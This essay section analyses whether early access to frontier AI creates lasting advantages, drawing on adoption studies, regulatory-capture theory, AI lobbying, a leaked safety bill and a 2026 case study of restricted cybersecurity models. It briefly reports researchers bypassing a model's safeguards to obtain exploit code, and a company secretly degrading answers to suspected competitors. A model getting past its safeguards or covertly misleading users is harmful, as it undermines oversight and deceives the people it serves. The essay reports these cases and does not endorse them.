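Independent studies have had mixed results. *Evolving with AI* (2026) analysed software developers' logs over time and found that the number of characters they typed rose by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users, so the gap was widening. But typing is a crude measure of useful work, and the developers chose whether to use AI, so the more active ones may have been keener to try it.

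In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers at a company tried AI agents on two days. Their solutions were worse than those written without AI, and inexperience with agents was a major reason. By the second day, the gap in code quality and readability had narrowed, but the gap in correctness mostly remained. Part of the improvement came from a change the researchers made to the agent's configuration, which another company could copy in an afternoon.

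Other findings suggest that AI helps beginners catch up. The review *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) found that generative AI usually helped people with less experience or weaker results the most. In one exception, the weakest quarter of business founders did worse with AI, probably because they couldn't recognise bad advice. Someone has to know a field fairly well to benefit from a model that is sometimes wrong.

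### Whether know-how carries over to the next model

Early users can stay ahead if what they learn from one model helps with the next. If 90% of a bank's know-how stays useful after each new model, 73% of what it first learned is still useful after three. If only half carries over each time, about 13% is. At one new model every six months, three models take a year and a half, but in a takeoff they might take a few months. Faster progress therefore makes know-how obsolete sooner, except for the part that applies to any model, such as knowing which decisions a person still has to check.

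Most of the evidence that know-how carries over is about whole companies. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) argues that the move to remote work changed whom firms hired, which prepared them to adopt generative AI later. It also argues that such sequences may lock in productivity gaps between leaders and laggards, but this is a prediction, since the paper's finding is about which firms adopt AI.

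*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in the workplace, found that the earliest adopters among American public companies were larger, more highly valued and richer in intangible assets such as software and brands. It warns that generative AI could widen the gaps between firms even when everyone can buy the same models. These companies were ahead before they adopted AI, so if they succeed later, that would be poor evidence that early access was the cause.

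Evidence from programming is less favourable to early adopters. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) studied open-source projects that adopted AI agents. According to the summary of this research in *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), projects sped up a great deal if agents were their first AI tool, but hardly at all if they had already used AI inside their code editors. Newcomers seem to have skipped a generation of tools and gained most of the benefit at once. The speed-ups don't show which group ended up faster, though, so newcomers may only have caught up with the earlier adopters.

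*A Few Pages of Markdown* also gives a reason why such know-how may be easy to copy. It measures a project's preparation for agents by the instruction files stored with its code, and links these files to a smaller loss of quality after the project starts using agents. Anyone can read these files in an open-source project. A bank would keep its files private, but an employee who moved to a competitor could write similar ones.

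An older generation of AI allows a more direct comparison of early and late adopters. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) classed firms as early adopters if they hired AI specialists in 2016 or 2017, and late adopters otherwise. It tested whether AI skills raised a firm's productivity more in fields where the technology was more mature. This effect was several times larger among late adopters, and statistically significant only for them. The paper concludes that firms which adopted AI too early missed the benefits of that maturity.

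"Late" is a loose label because it covers every firm that hired no AI specialists in those two years. Among the late adopters, AI skills alone were also associated with lower productivity, so being late helped only where the technology was ready. These firms had years to wait for it to mature, which firms might not have in a takeoff.

### Pioneers and latecomers

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, including pioneers that no longer existed. Earlier research had found that the first company in a market usually kept a large share of it, but had overstated this advantage by leaving out the pioneers that failed. The study found that 47% of pioneers failed, and that pioneers held an average of only 10% of their markets. The companies that led early in a market's growth had entered an average of 13 years after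 the pioneer, but only 8% of them failed, and their average share was 28%.

The comparison is biased towards these early leaders because Golder and Tellis selected them for their success. But the failure rate of pioneers doesn't depend on that comparison, and it is a good reason to doubt that being first is enough. Lieberman and Montgomery had already listed some of the reasons pioneers fail. Followers can copy what the pioneer paid to discover, and can wait until it is clear which technology will win. The pioneer may also be slow to abandon its investment in an older technology.

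Followers in AI would save money as well. Suppose the early bank tries ten uses of its model, at a cost of $1 million each, and two of them work. A competitor that copies those two pays $2 million instead of $10 million. If the price of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a competitor that starts ten months later also pays only about 15 cents for each dollar the early bank paid. It can spend the savings on a newer and better model.

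The followers in Golder and Tellis's study could buy what they needed to compete, and had an average of 13 years to do it. Ordinary markets for AI are similar in some ways. An early user's lead will probably fade if competitors can buy the same model, see what worked, and still find customers willing to switch. This applies to the bank's lending department and to most uses of AI that make a familiar task cheaper.

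Those with early access are more likely to keep their gains if something that competitors can't get later, such as the last large grid connection in a region, is sold during their head start. They also have the advantage in contests that happen only once. If a pharmaceutical company uses a model to patent a drug two months before a competitor would have found it, the company keeps the market, and the competitor gains nothing by buying the same model afterwards. In markets like these, even a short head start can matter for decades, with or without a rapid takeoff.

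A takeoff would make such contests more frequent, because more inventions and more purchases of land or chips would happen during a head start of the same length. It would also leave followers less time to copy. Adoption can even out slowly. In Anthropic's Economic Index, the five US states with the highest use of Claude per person accounted for 30% of the total in August 2025 and 24% six months later. At that pace, all states would use Claude about equally in another five to nine years. The gap between countries was growing slightly.

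A competitor that needed five years to reorganise around AI would fall only a little behind if the technology changed slowly, but in a rapid takeoff it could miss the equivalent of decades of progress. By then the first holder's know-how might be out of date, but the holder would still have any land, patents and customers it had acquired. Latecomers therefore have the greatest advantage when they can copy the first holder before the scarce assets run out. AI could speed up the copying by advising competitors on how to reorganise, although people would still have to learn their new jobs at their usual speed.

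## Whether the first holders can write the rules and block redistribution

The patents, land and contracts that outlast a head start have value only because a state enforces them. The same state can tax them, restrict them or take them away. Early holders therefore keep their gains in the long run only if political decisions favor them. The argument's last two premises are that early holders will shape the rules for everyone else and can resist later attempts to redistribute their gains.

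### Why industries often get the rules they want

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because a state can pay them subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Economists call the result regulatory capture. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not let a new major airline into the market since 1938.

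A restriction on access to AI can be justified and still profit those who already have access. Suppose a government allows only vetted organisations to use the strongest cybersecurity models, and a bank with early access is already on the list. Each additional bank that passes the vetting would take away some of its advantage, so it has a reason to support strict vetting, and it can honestly present this as caution. Bruce Yandle (1983) called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut legal competitors for a day.

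Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a small group can defeat a much larger one. Suppose a rule gives five companies $200 million each and costs 100 million people $20 each. The public loses twice as much as the companies gain, but each company would spend several million dollars to defend the rule, while hardly anyone would spend an evening fighting it to save $20. Those left out of early access are harder to organise than most groups that lose from a rule, because some are companies that don't exist yet and others are in foreign countries and have no vote where the rule is made.

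Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that companies can gain from rules that cost them money. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on safety evaluations. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, and half of revenue for a start-up that earns $40 million. If the start-up leaves the market, the large developer may gain more than the $20 million it spends.

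Legislators know that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies, and they often exempt them. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Amodei liked SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, partly because it treats large and small developers differently, and that he wanted to avoid even the suspicion of holding back competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill published in June 2026 would put binding requirements only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a threshold protects start-ups, but not a challenger that has grown past it and is still far behind the leaders. A compliance cost of $20 million would be 3.3% of revenue for a challenger with $600 million a year, compared with 0.1% for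 a leader with $20 billion.

Captured rules do end, though often slowly. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, after four decades of protection, and closed the Civil Aeronautics Board a few years later.

### Money in Washington

AI companies' lobbying spending has risen quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the US government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, summarising the Financial Times, reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million.

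Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI developers, their executives and their investors gave to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some of the groups don't have to disclose their donors. Campaign Legal Center, which advocates tighter limits on money in politics, compares the spending to the cryptocurrency industry's campaign against strict regulation. But the total includes donors who disagree about regulation, so it overstates the money behind any one policy.

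These figures only partly support the premise about rule-writing, because the companies that spend the most on lobbying aren't those with the best models. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any large technology company. Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million in the first half of the year, roughly what they had spent in earlier years. Lobbying budgets seem to depend more on a company's size and how many laws affect it than on whether it has a frontier model first.

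Early access might also bring influence because officials need someone to explain what the newest models can do, and the developers know most about models that nobody else has used. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a similar belief as a long-standing part of Anthropic's strategy. The belief is that a leading AI company gets a say in policy discussions in Washington, which it can use to argue for adequate safety rules. This is close to the fourth premise, but it also assumes the company has good intentions.

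The industry has had mixed results so far. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A later attempt to override state laws also failed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In March 2026 the Trump administration again proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI safety rules. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the plan, but lawmakers in states with strict AI laws criticised it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

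The industry may be better at weakening rules than at preventing them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Industry capture of legislators would produce this pattern, but so would legislators who aren't sure how to regulate a new technology and copy the best existing practice. Only legislators of the second kind would tighten the rules as they learned more.

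### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

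Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency or official could suspend it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but would leave laws on child safety and civil rights alone. Independent evaluators would check the developers' models, and the developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

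Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Hashim's main objections are these:

- Evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The court would decide without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users, but the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.
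- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter.

The last objection matters most for lock-in, because a law that no agency can update stays as it is until Congress acts, and Congress has so far struggled to pass any law on frontier AI. In a rapid takeoff, most of the important decisions could be made during a few years of delay. Hashim does say the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

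Anthropic defended the draft bill's purpose but conceded some of the details. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the draft contained proposals the company had advocated since June. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then published a longer reply, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) reproduces with objections.

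Cimino wrote that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that Anthropic would revise its wording to leave states a larger role. He said the thresholds came from California law and might need another look. He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He added that the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place.

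Mowshowitz answered that ordinary safety law weighs harms against benefits, but some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. He thought the draft put Anthropic's business interests first.

The draft is poor evidence that Anthropic was trying to raise its rivals' costs, because the terms would apply equally to Anthropic and its competitors. It fits better with Anthropic trying to protect itself from the government, which had forced it to withdraw two models in June. The terms would incidentally protect every other frontier developer too. None of the provisions described above would decide who may use a model, but a government that has trouble suspending a model would probably also have trouble imposing conditions on its use.

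Such efforts are also vulnerable to public criticism. Within four days of Politico publishing the draft, Anthropic had promised to rewrite part of it. But the critics succeeded because someone leaked the draft, and companies often suggest wording to legislators without the text leaking.

### Divided companies and hostile bills

AI companies often disagree about regulation, which makes regulatory capture harder. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic opposed the plan to override state AI laws, while most technology companies stayed on good terms with the administration. Anthropic (2025) then endorsed SB 53. It has also broken with other technology companies over a Massachusetts bill that would require developers to hire independent evaluators to check their models for catastrophic risks every four months.

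Amodei has had trouble persuading others to accept the rules he favours. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 1 December 2026) reports that his latest proposals, which would apply to every frontier developer, were poorly received outside Anthropic. When rich companies lobby against each other, the public may benefit, because at least one of them will pay to point out flaws in the others' proposals.

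Leading developers disagree about safety testing, but they would all lose something if a law forced them to share their best internal models with competitors, so they would have a common interest in stopping it. Customers with early access might join them in opposing it.

Politicians have also proposed laws that all the companies would dislike. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a stronger bill. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to:

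- ban AI systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, and systems capable of disempowering humanity
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies

The industry clearly doesn't control what legislators propose. It's less clear whether it controls what they pass, because neither bill has become law. When Sanders and Casar announced the ban, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that its support was unclear, but noted that Sanders and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon both oppose data centres. Opposition from both the left and the right is unusual, and it weakens Olson's argument in this case. People may be hard to organise over $20 each, but they're easier to organise when they fear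 for their jobs or don't want a data centre next door. According to a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area.

Compromise bills can draw opposition from several sides at once. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws would make it harmful overall. If every proposal has enough opponents to stop it, developers will continue to decide who gets access to frontier models. Early holders may therefore be able to keep their advantage without writing the rules, as long as nobody else writes them.

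### Rules that need no legislature

Developers already write some rules, through their terms of service and how their models behave. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, calls this private governance. A company's terms can determine what research customers may do, how long it keeps their data and when it may close an account. Marciniak sees the greatest danger when people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how the provider makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal.

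Anthropic once adopted a policy that allowed its product to give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing AI systems, without telling them. Researchers objected, and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the decision mattered less than the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it.

Anthropic could introduce or drop the policy quickly because no legislature had to approve it. A developer's freedom to make such rules depends mainly on competition. An unpopular policy loses the developer money if customers can switch to an equally good model, but only goodwill if they can't.

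### What trading could fix

Rules that favour the first holders might not matter much if those holders could sell their privileges. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the rights end up with whoever values them most, regardless of who had them first.

Suppose a developer gives early access to a games studio, which expects to make $2 million from it. A drug company without access could make $5 million. If the studio can sell its place, the two companies will agree on a price between $2 million and $5 million, and the drug company will use the model. The drug company would also have used the model if the developer had picked it at the start.

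The first choice still affects who gets rich. In one case the studio has $3 million, and in the other the drug company keeps all $5 million. Coase's argument is about who uses a right, but the worry about lock-in is largely about wealth and power, so his argument would address only part of that worry even if trading worked perfectly.

Pollution permits are a good test of whether trading can make it irrelevant who held a resource first. Under a cap-and-trade system, a government limits total emissions, hands out permits and lets companies trade them. In *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2011), Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins examined whether the final use of permits was independent of who got them first. They found support for this in some systems but not all. Market power and trading costs were among the things that could make the first allocation affect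 final use.

Access to frontier AI is much further from Coase's conditions. Developers' business terms commonly forbid customers to resell access. A developer that restricts a model for safety reasons has to forbid resale, since otherwise a criminal could buy access from a vetted bank. A few developers control the supply, and they have little reason to sell a competitor exclusive use of a model that helps them build the next one.

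Customers who can't resell a model can sometimes sell services that use it. A bank, for example, can process other lenders' loan applications for a fee, which gives those lenders some of the benefit. This works for ordinary services, but the bank still decides what to sell and to whom.

### The transitional gains trap

Coase's argument also suggests a way to undo an early allocation. If broader access is worth more to everyone else than exclusivity is worth to the holder, they could pay the holder to give it up. Gordon Tullock's *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975) explains why such a buyout is difficult.

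Suppose a privilege adds $10 million a year to its holder's profits for ten years. If investors expect a 10% return on similar investments, they will pay about $61 million for it today. The first holder sells it at that price and keeps the money. The buyer then collects $10 million a year, but this is no better than the return it could have earned by investing the $61 million elsewhere, even though it looks like a privileged company from outside.

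Suppose the government opens access to everyone after two years. The buyer has received $20 million and loses eight more years of income, worth about $53 million at that point. The first holder, who profited from the sale, loses nothing. The buyer will fight the reform as hard as the first holder would have if it had not sold, and its complaint is fair because it paid full price for the access it is losing.

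A government could compensate the buyer. If open access were worth $15 million a year to everyone else, the remaining eight years would be worth about $80 million to them, more than enough to cover the $53 million. But someone has to collect the money. If a thousand firms would benefit, each would owe $53,000 and would prefer to let the others pay, which is the free-rider problem Olson described.

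A company usually can't sell its place on an access list, but its investors can sell their shares. According to Campaign Legal Center, OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at close to $1 trillion and are moving towards listing on stock exchanges. If a tenth of such a valuation came from the profits investors expect the company to make by keeping its best models to itself, a law that opened access would cost shareholders about $100 billion. After a listing, many of those shareholders would be pension funds that had paid the full price, while employees and early investors who had already sold would keep their gains. If a government taxed early investors' gains when they sold, the tax would fall on them rather than on the later buyers.

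Tullock's trap is weaker where outsiders can get around a privilege without abolishing it. New York required taxi owners to hold a permit called a medallion, and the price of one passed $1 million in the early 2010s. After ride-hailing apps arrived, medallion prices fell by more than four-fifths, even though the city had not abolished them. Many owners were drivers with large loans, and the losses ruined some.

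Open-weight models could reduce the value of exclusive access to a restricted frontier model. If a free equivalent appears after six months, that access is worth about $5 million in Tullock's example instead of $61 million, and its holders have little to defend. The trap is therefore most likely with privileges that don't go out of date, such as land, grid connections, or a guaranteed place on the access list for every future model.

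### Reforms with uncertain winners

People who would gain from broader access may vote against it because they don't know they would gain. Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik described this problem in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). Suppose 100 firms in an industry vote on whether everyone should have a model that a few of them now use. Opening access would earn 60 firms $5 million each and cost the other 40 firms $3 million each. The industry would gain a net $180 million, and if every firm knew which group it was in, the reform would pass 60 to 40.

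But suppose only 45 firms are sure they would gain. The other 55 know that 15 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but not which. Each of the 55 has an expected loss of about $0.8 million, so they vote against the reform and it fails 55 to 45.

If a government imposed the reform anyway, the firms would soon learn which group they were in, and 60 of them would vote to keep it. An arrangement can therefore persist even though most people would prefer the alternative once they had tried it. A developer that publishes a model's weights avoids the vote, because nobody can reverse the decision even if it turns out badly.

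A takeoff would probably make this problem worse, because a firm can't easily predict how it would do with a model much stronger than any it has used. Temporary trials would help by letting firms find out before they vote.

### Holders who no longer need anyone

The obstacles described so far also protect taxi owners, farmers and airlines, and governments have sometimes overcome them. A takeoff could add a new obstacle. People with wealth and power have usually needed other people's labour, taxes or consent, which gave those people bargaining power. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that nineteenth-century elites gave more people the vote because they feared revolution. If AI could do the work, pay for the state and defend it, elites would have less to fear and less reason to make a deal.

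A simple bargaining model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the holder of the best AI and everyone else can produce 100 units of income a year by working together. Alone, the holder could produce 20 and the others 5, since they don't have the holder's machines or land. A standard assumption is that each side gets what it could produce alone plus half of the gain from cooperating.

| Situation | Produced together | Holder alone | Everyone else alone | Everyone else receives |
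|---|---|---|---|---|
| The holder needs other people's work | 100 | 20 | 5 | 42.5 |
| AI does most of the work | 100 | 90 | 5 | 7.5 |
| AI does most of the work, and output is ten times larger | 1,000 | 900 | 5 | 52.5 |

When the holder can do nearly everything without them, the others' income falls from 42.5 to 7.5. If output also grows tenfold, their income rises to 52.5, more than at the start, but their share falls from 42.5% to about 5%. If AI could do all the work, cooperation would add nothing, and the others would get only what they could make alone, plus whatever the holder chose to give or a government made it give.

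Nobody is in a position to write the rules and block redistribution today. AI companies depend on chip factories, power stations, customers and courts, and their own employees are still a bottleneck. The people they depend on would lose their bargaining power as AI took over one kind of work after another, including the physical work of building and running the machines. While they still had that power, they could use it to get guarantees.

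Such guarantees depend on who could enforce them later. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2003) points out that people who hold political power can't easily make binding promises about how they will use it, because no one above them can enforce those promises. A court can enforce a company's promise, but a government's promise to share the gains from AI is only as strong as the institutions that could still overrule the government. This is one reason to make such agreements before anyone knows who will win.

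### What the replies assume

A state can tax a company, break it up, take its property or arrest its managers. Data centres are also large, need a great deal of electricity, and can't be hidden or quickly moved abroad. Many people therefore think states would still have more power than any company. This assumes that the holder is a company and that the government is willing and able to act against it. Lobbying and election spending affect the government's willingness. Its ability depends partly on whether it can manage without the company, since a government whose army or tax office runs on the company's models would find it awkward to shut the company down. The argument fails if the government is itself the holder, or if the company's leaders and the government are on the same side.

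Another answer is that sharing would become cheap. If the economy grew a hundredfold and the holders owned all of it, they could give everyone else an amount equal to the world's entire income today and still keep 99%. This assumes that the holders care at least a little about other people and that sharing doesn't threaten their position.

The second assumption is more doubtful for access than for money. A holder could pay everyone a generous income without creating a competitor, but access to the best model could help someone build a rival model or organise an opposition. Abundance doesn't help much with power either, because one person can usually gain power only if others lose it. This reply therefore gives some reason to expect that people without early access would be rich by today's standards, but much less reason to expect they would ever get the same access as the first holders.

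A commercial argument against lock-in is that developers lose income they need for chips if they keep their best models to themselves. This assumes that several developers are close enough to compete, that customers still have money to spend, and that a developer earns more by selling access to its model than by using the model itself. All three assumptions hold today for most uses of AI. If AI replaced most paid work, ordinary people would have less to spend unless they owned shares or received payments from the state. And if a developer could use its model to invent drugs or trade securities more profitably than its customers could, it might enter those businesses itself.

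The replies also depend on each other. Sellers need customers with money, and if wages disappear, that money has to come from owners who choose to share or from a state that taxes them. A state that is still independent can supply that income, keep several developers in business and enforce promises to share. The hardest case would be a government that holds the best AI itself and no longer needs its citizens' work, taxes or military service, because only goodwill would make it share.

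## Claude Mythos in 2026 as a test of the argument

In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic about who could use its best models, and Anthropic complied the same evening. The models were versions of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had given to a few dozen organisations in April and was opening to others in stages. By the end of November, access had been restricted, broadened several times, suddenly withdrawn and restricted again. These changes therefore test most of the argument's premises, though only at the speed of progress in 2026.

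### From a closed list to a public model

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million of free usage. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when the project was announced. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called the launch a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

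Anthropic said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break into a system. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would misuse them, and wanted defenders to start work first. It didn't plan to release the Preview to the public, but it eventually wanted all its customers to be able to use models of that strength, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous answers.

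On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It looked for organisations where an attack on their software could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

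One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were good enough and launched two versions of a single new model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked the requests and passed anything that looked like hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation to a weaker model. Organisations that already had the Preview could move to Claude Mythos 5, which lacked the restrictions on cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in less than three months Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version.

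Fable 5 stayed public for three days. On the evening of 12 June the government, citing national security, barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by every frontier developer.

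Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had set off the dispute by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

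The government restored access to Mythos 5 in stages. On 26 June it approved access for a set of American organisations, which Fortune (2026) put at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones.

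In August Anthropic began letting business customers use Mythos 5 indirectly. The model scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't give it other instructions. Anthropic reasons in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that criminals have little use for a model they can't steer.

In October Anthropic opened applications for direct use. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

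- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission. Up to 75 people in each organisation can use it, and a decision should take about two weeks.
- Specialized Access is for testing the most critical systems, such as power grids and flight software. It allows up to 25 users, has no target time, and involves the US government in every review.

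Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* and *Claude Fable 5.2* describe the latest versions, from November, which keep the same division between vetted organisations and the public. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

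### How long the head start lasted

The length of the partners' head start depends on who was waiting and what they were waiting for.

| Who | What they could use | From | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 150 more organisations | Mythos Preview | 2 June, once they met Anthropic's security requirements | 56 or more |
| The public | Fable 5, with a weaker model answering on hacking, biology and chemistry | 9 June, with a break from 12 June to 1 July | 63 |
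| Business customers on Enterprise plans | Mythos 5's reports on their own code | 21 August | 136 |
| Security workers who pass Anthropic's checks | Mythos 5.1, for approved security work | 6 October | 182 |
| Everyone else | Mythos without the cybersecurity safeguards | Not by the end of November | – |

The public waited 63 days for Fable 5, then lost it three days later under the government's order and waited another 19. A partner that kept the Preview throughout therefore had about 82 days of access while the public had nothing comparable, not counting the weeks before the announcement.

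For most purposes the head start then ended. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. A bank that wants a model to process loan applications loses almost nothing by being off the list. The price has fallen too. In April, partners who had used up their credits were to pay $25 per million input tokens for the Preview, and anyone can now use Fable 5.2 for $8. People who expect leads to erode would have predicted something close to this.

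In cybersecurity, the restricted tier is still in place almost six months after the public release. Anthropic moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the most permissive tier, so the founding members' places have outlasted the model they were granted for. A newcomer has to show that it is authorized to test critical systems, describe work that it can't do with Red Team Access, and then wait for Anthropic and the government to review its case.

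A place in the top tier may be worth less than this suggests. Anthropic says most organisations defending critical infrastructure don't need one. Members also stay ahead only if they keep getting new models. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on two of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, by 67.6% to 61.7% and by 81.3% to 78.3%. The verification programme promises its members new models as they arrive, which could keep renewing their advantage as long as Anthropic keeps the promise.

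### What the partners found and what got repaired

Early on, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It combined several other flaws, in the core of Linux, to take complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

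By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said at the time that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them.

Independent counts of recorded and repaired flaws are much lower. Early in the programme, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck searched the public catalogue of software flaws and found 75 entries that mentioned Anthropic. According to the website State of AI, only 40 of them might have come from Glasswing, and 28 of those were in the Firefox browser. An early search would miss many flaws, because Anthropic withholds details until a repair is ready. But in November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, in Infosecurity Magazine, described a later VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed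 and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded repair. Partners may have repaired many more in their private code.

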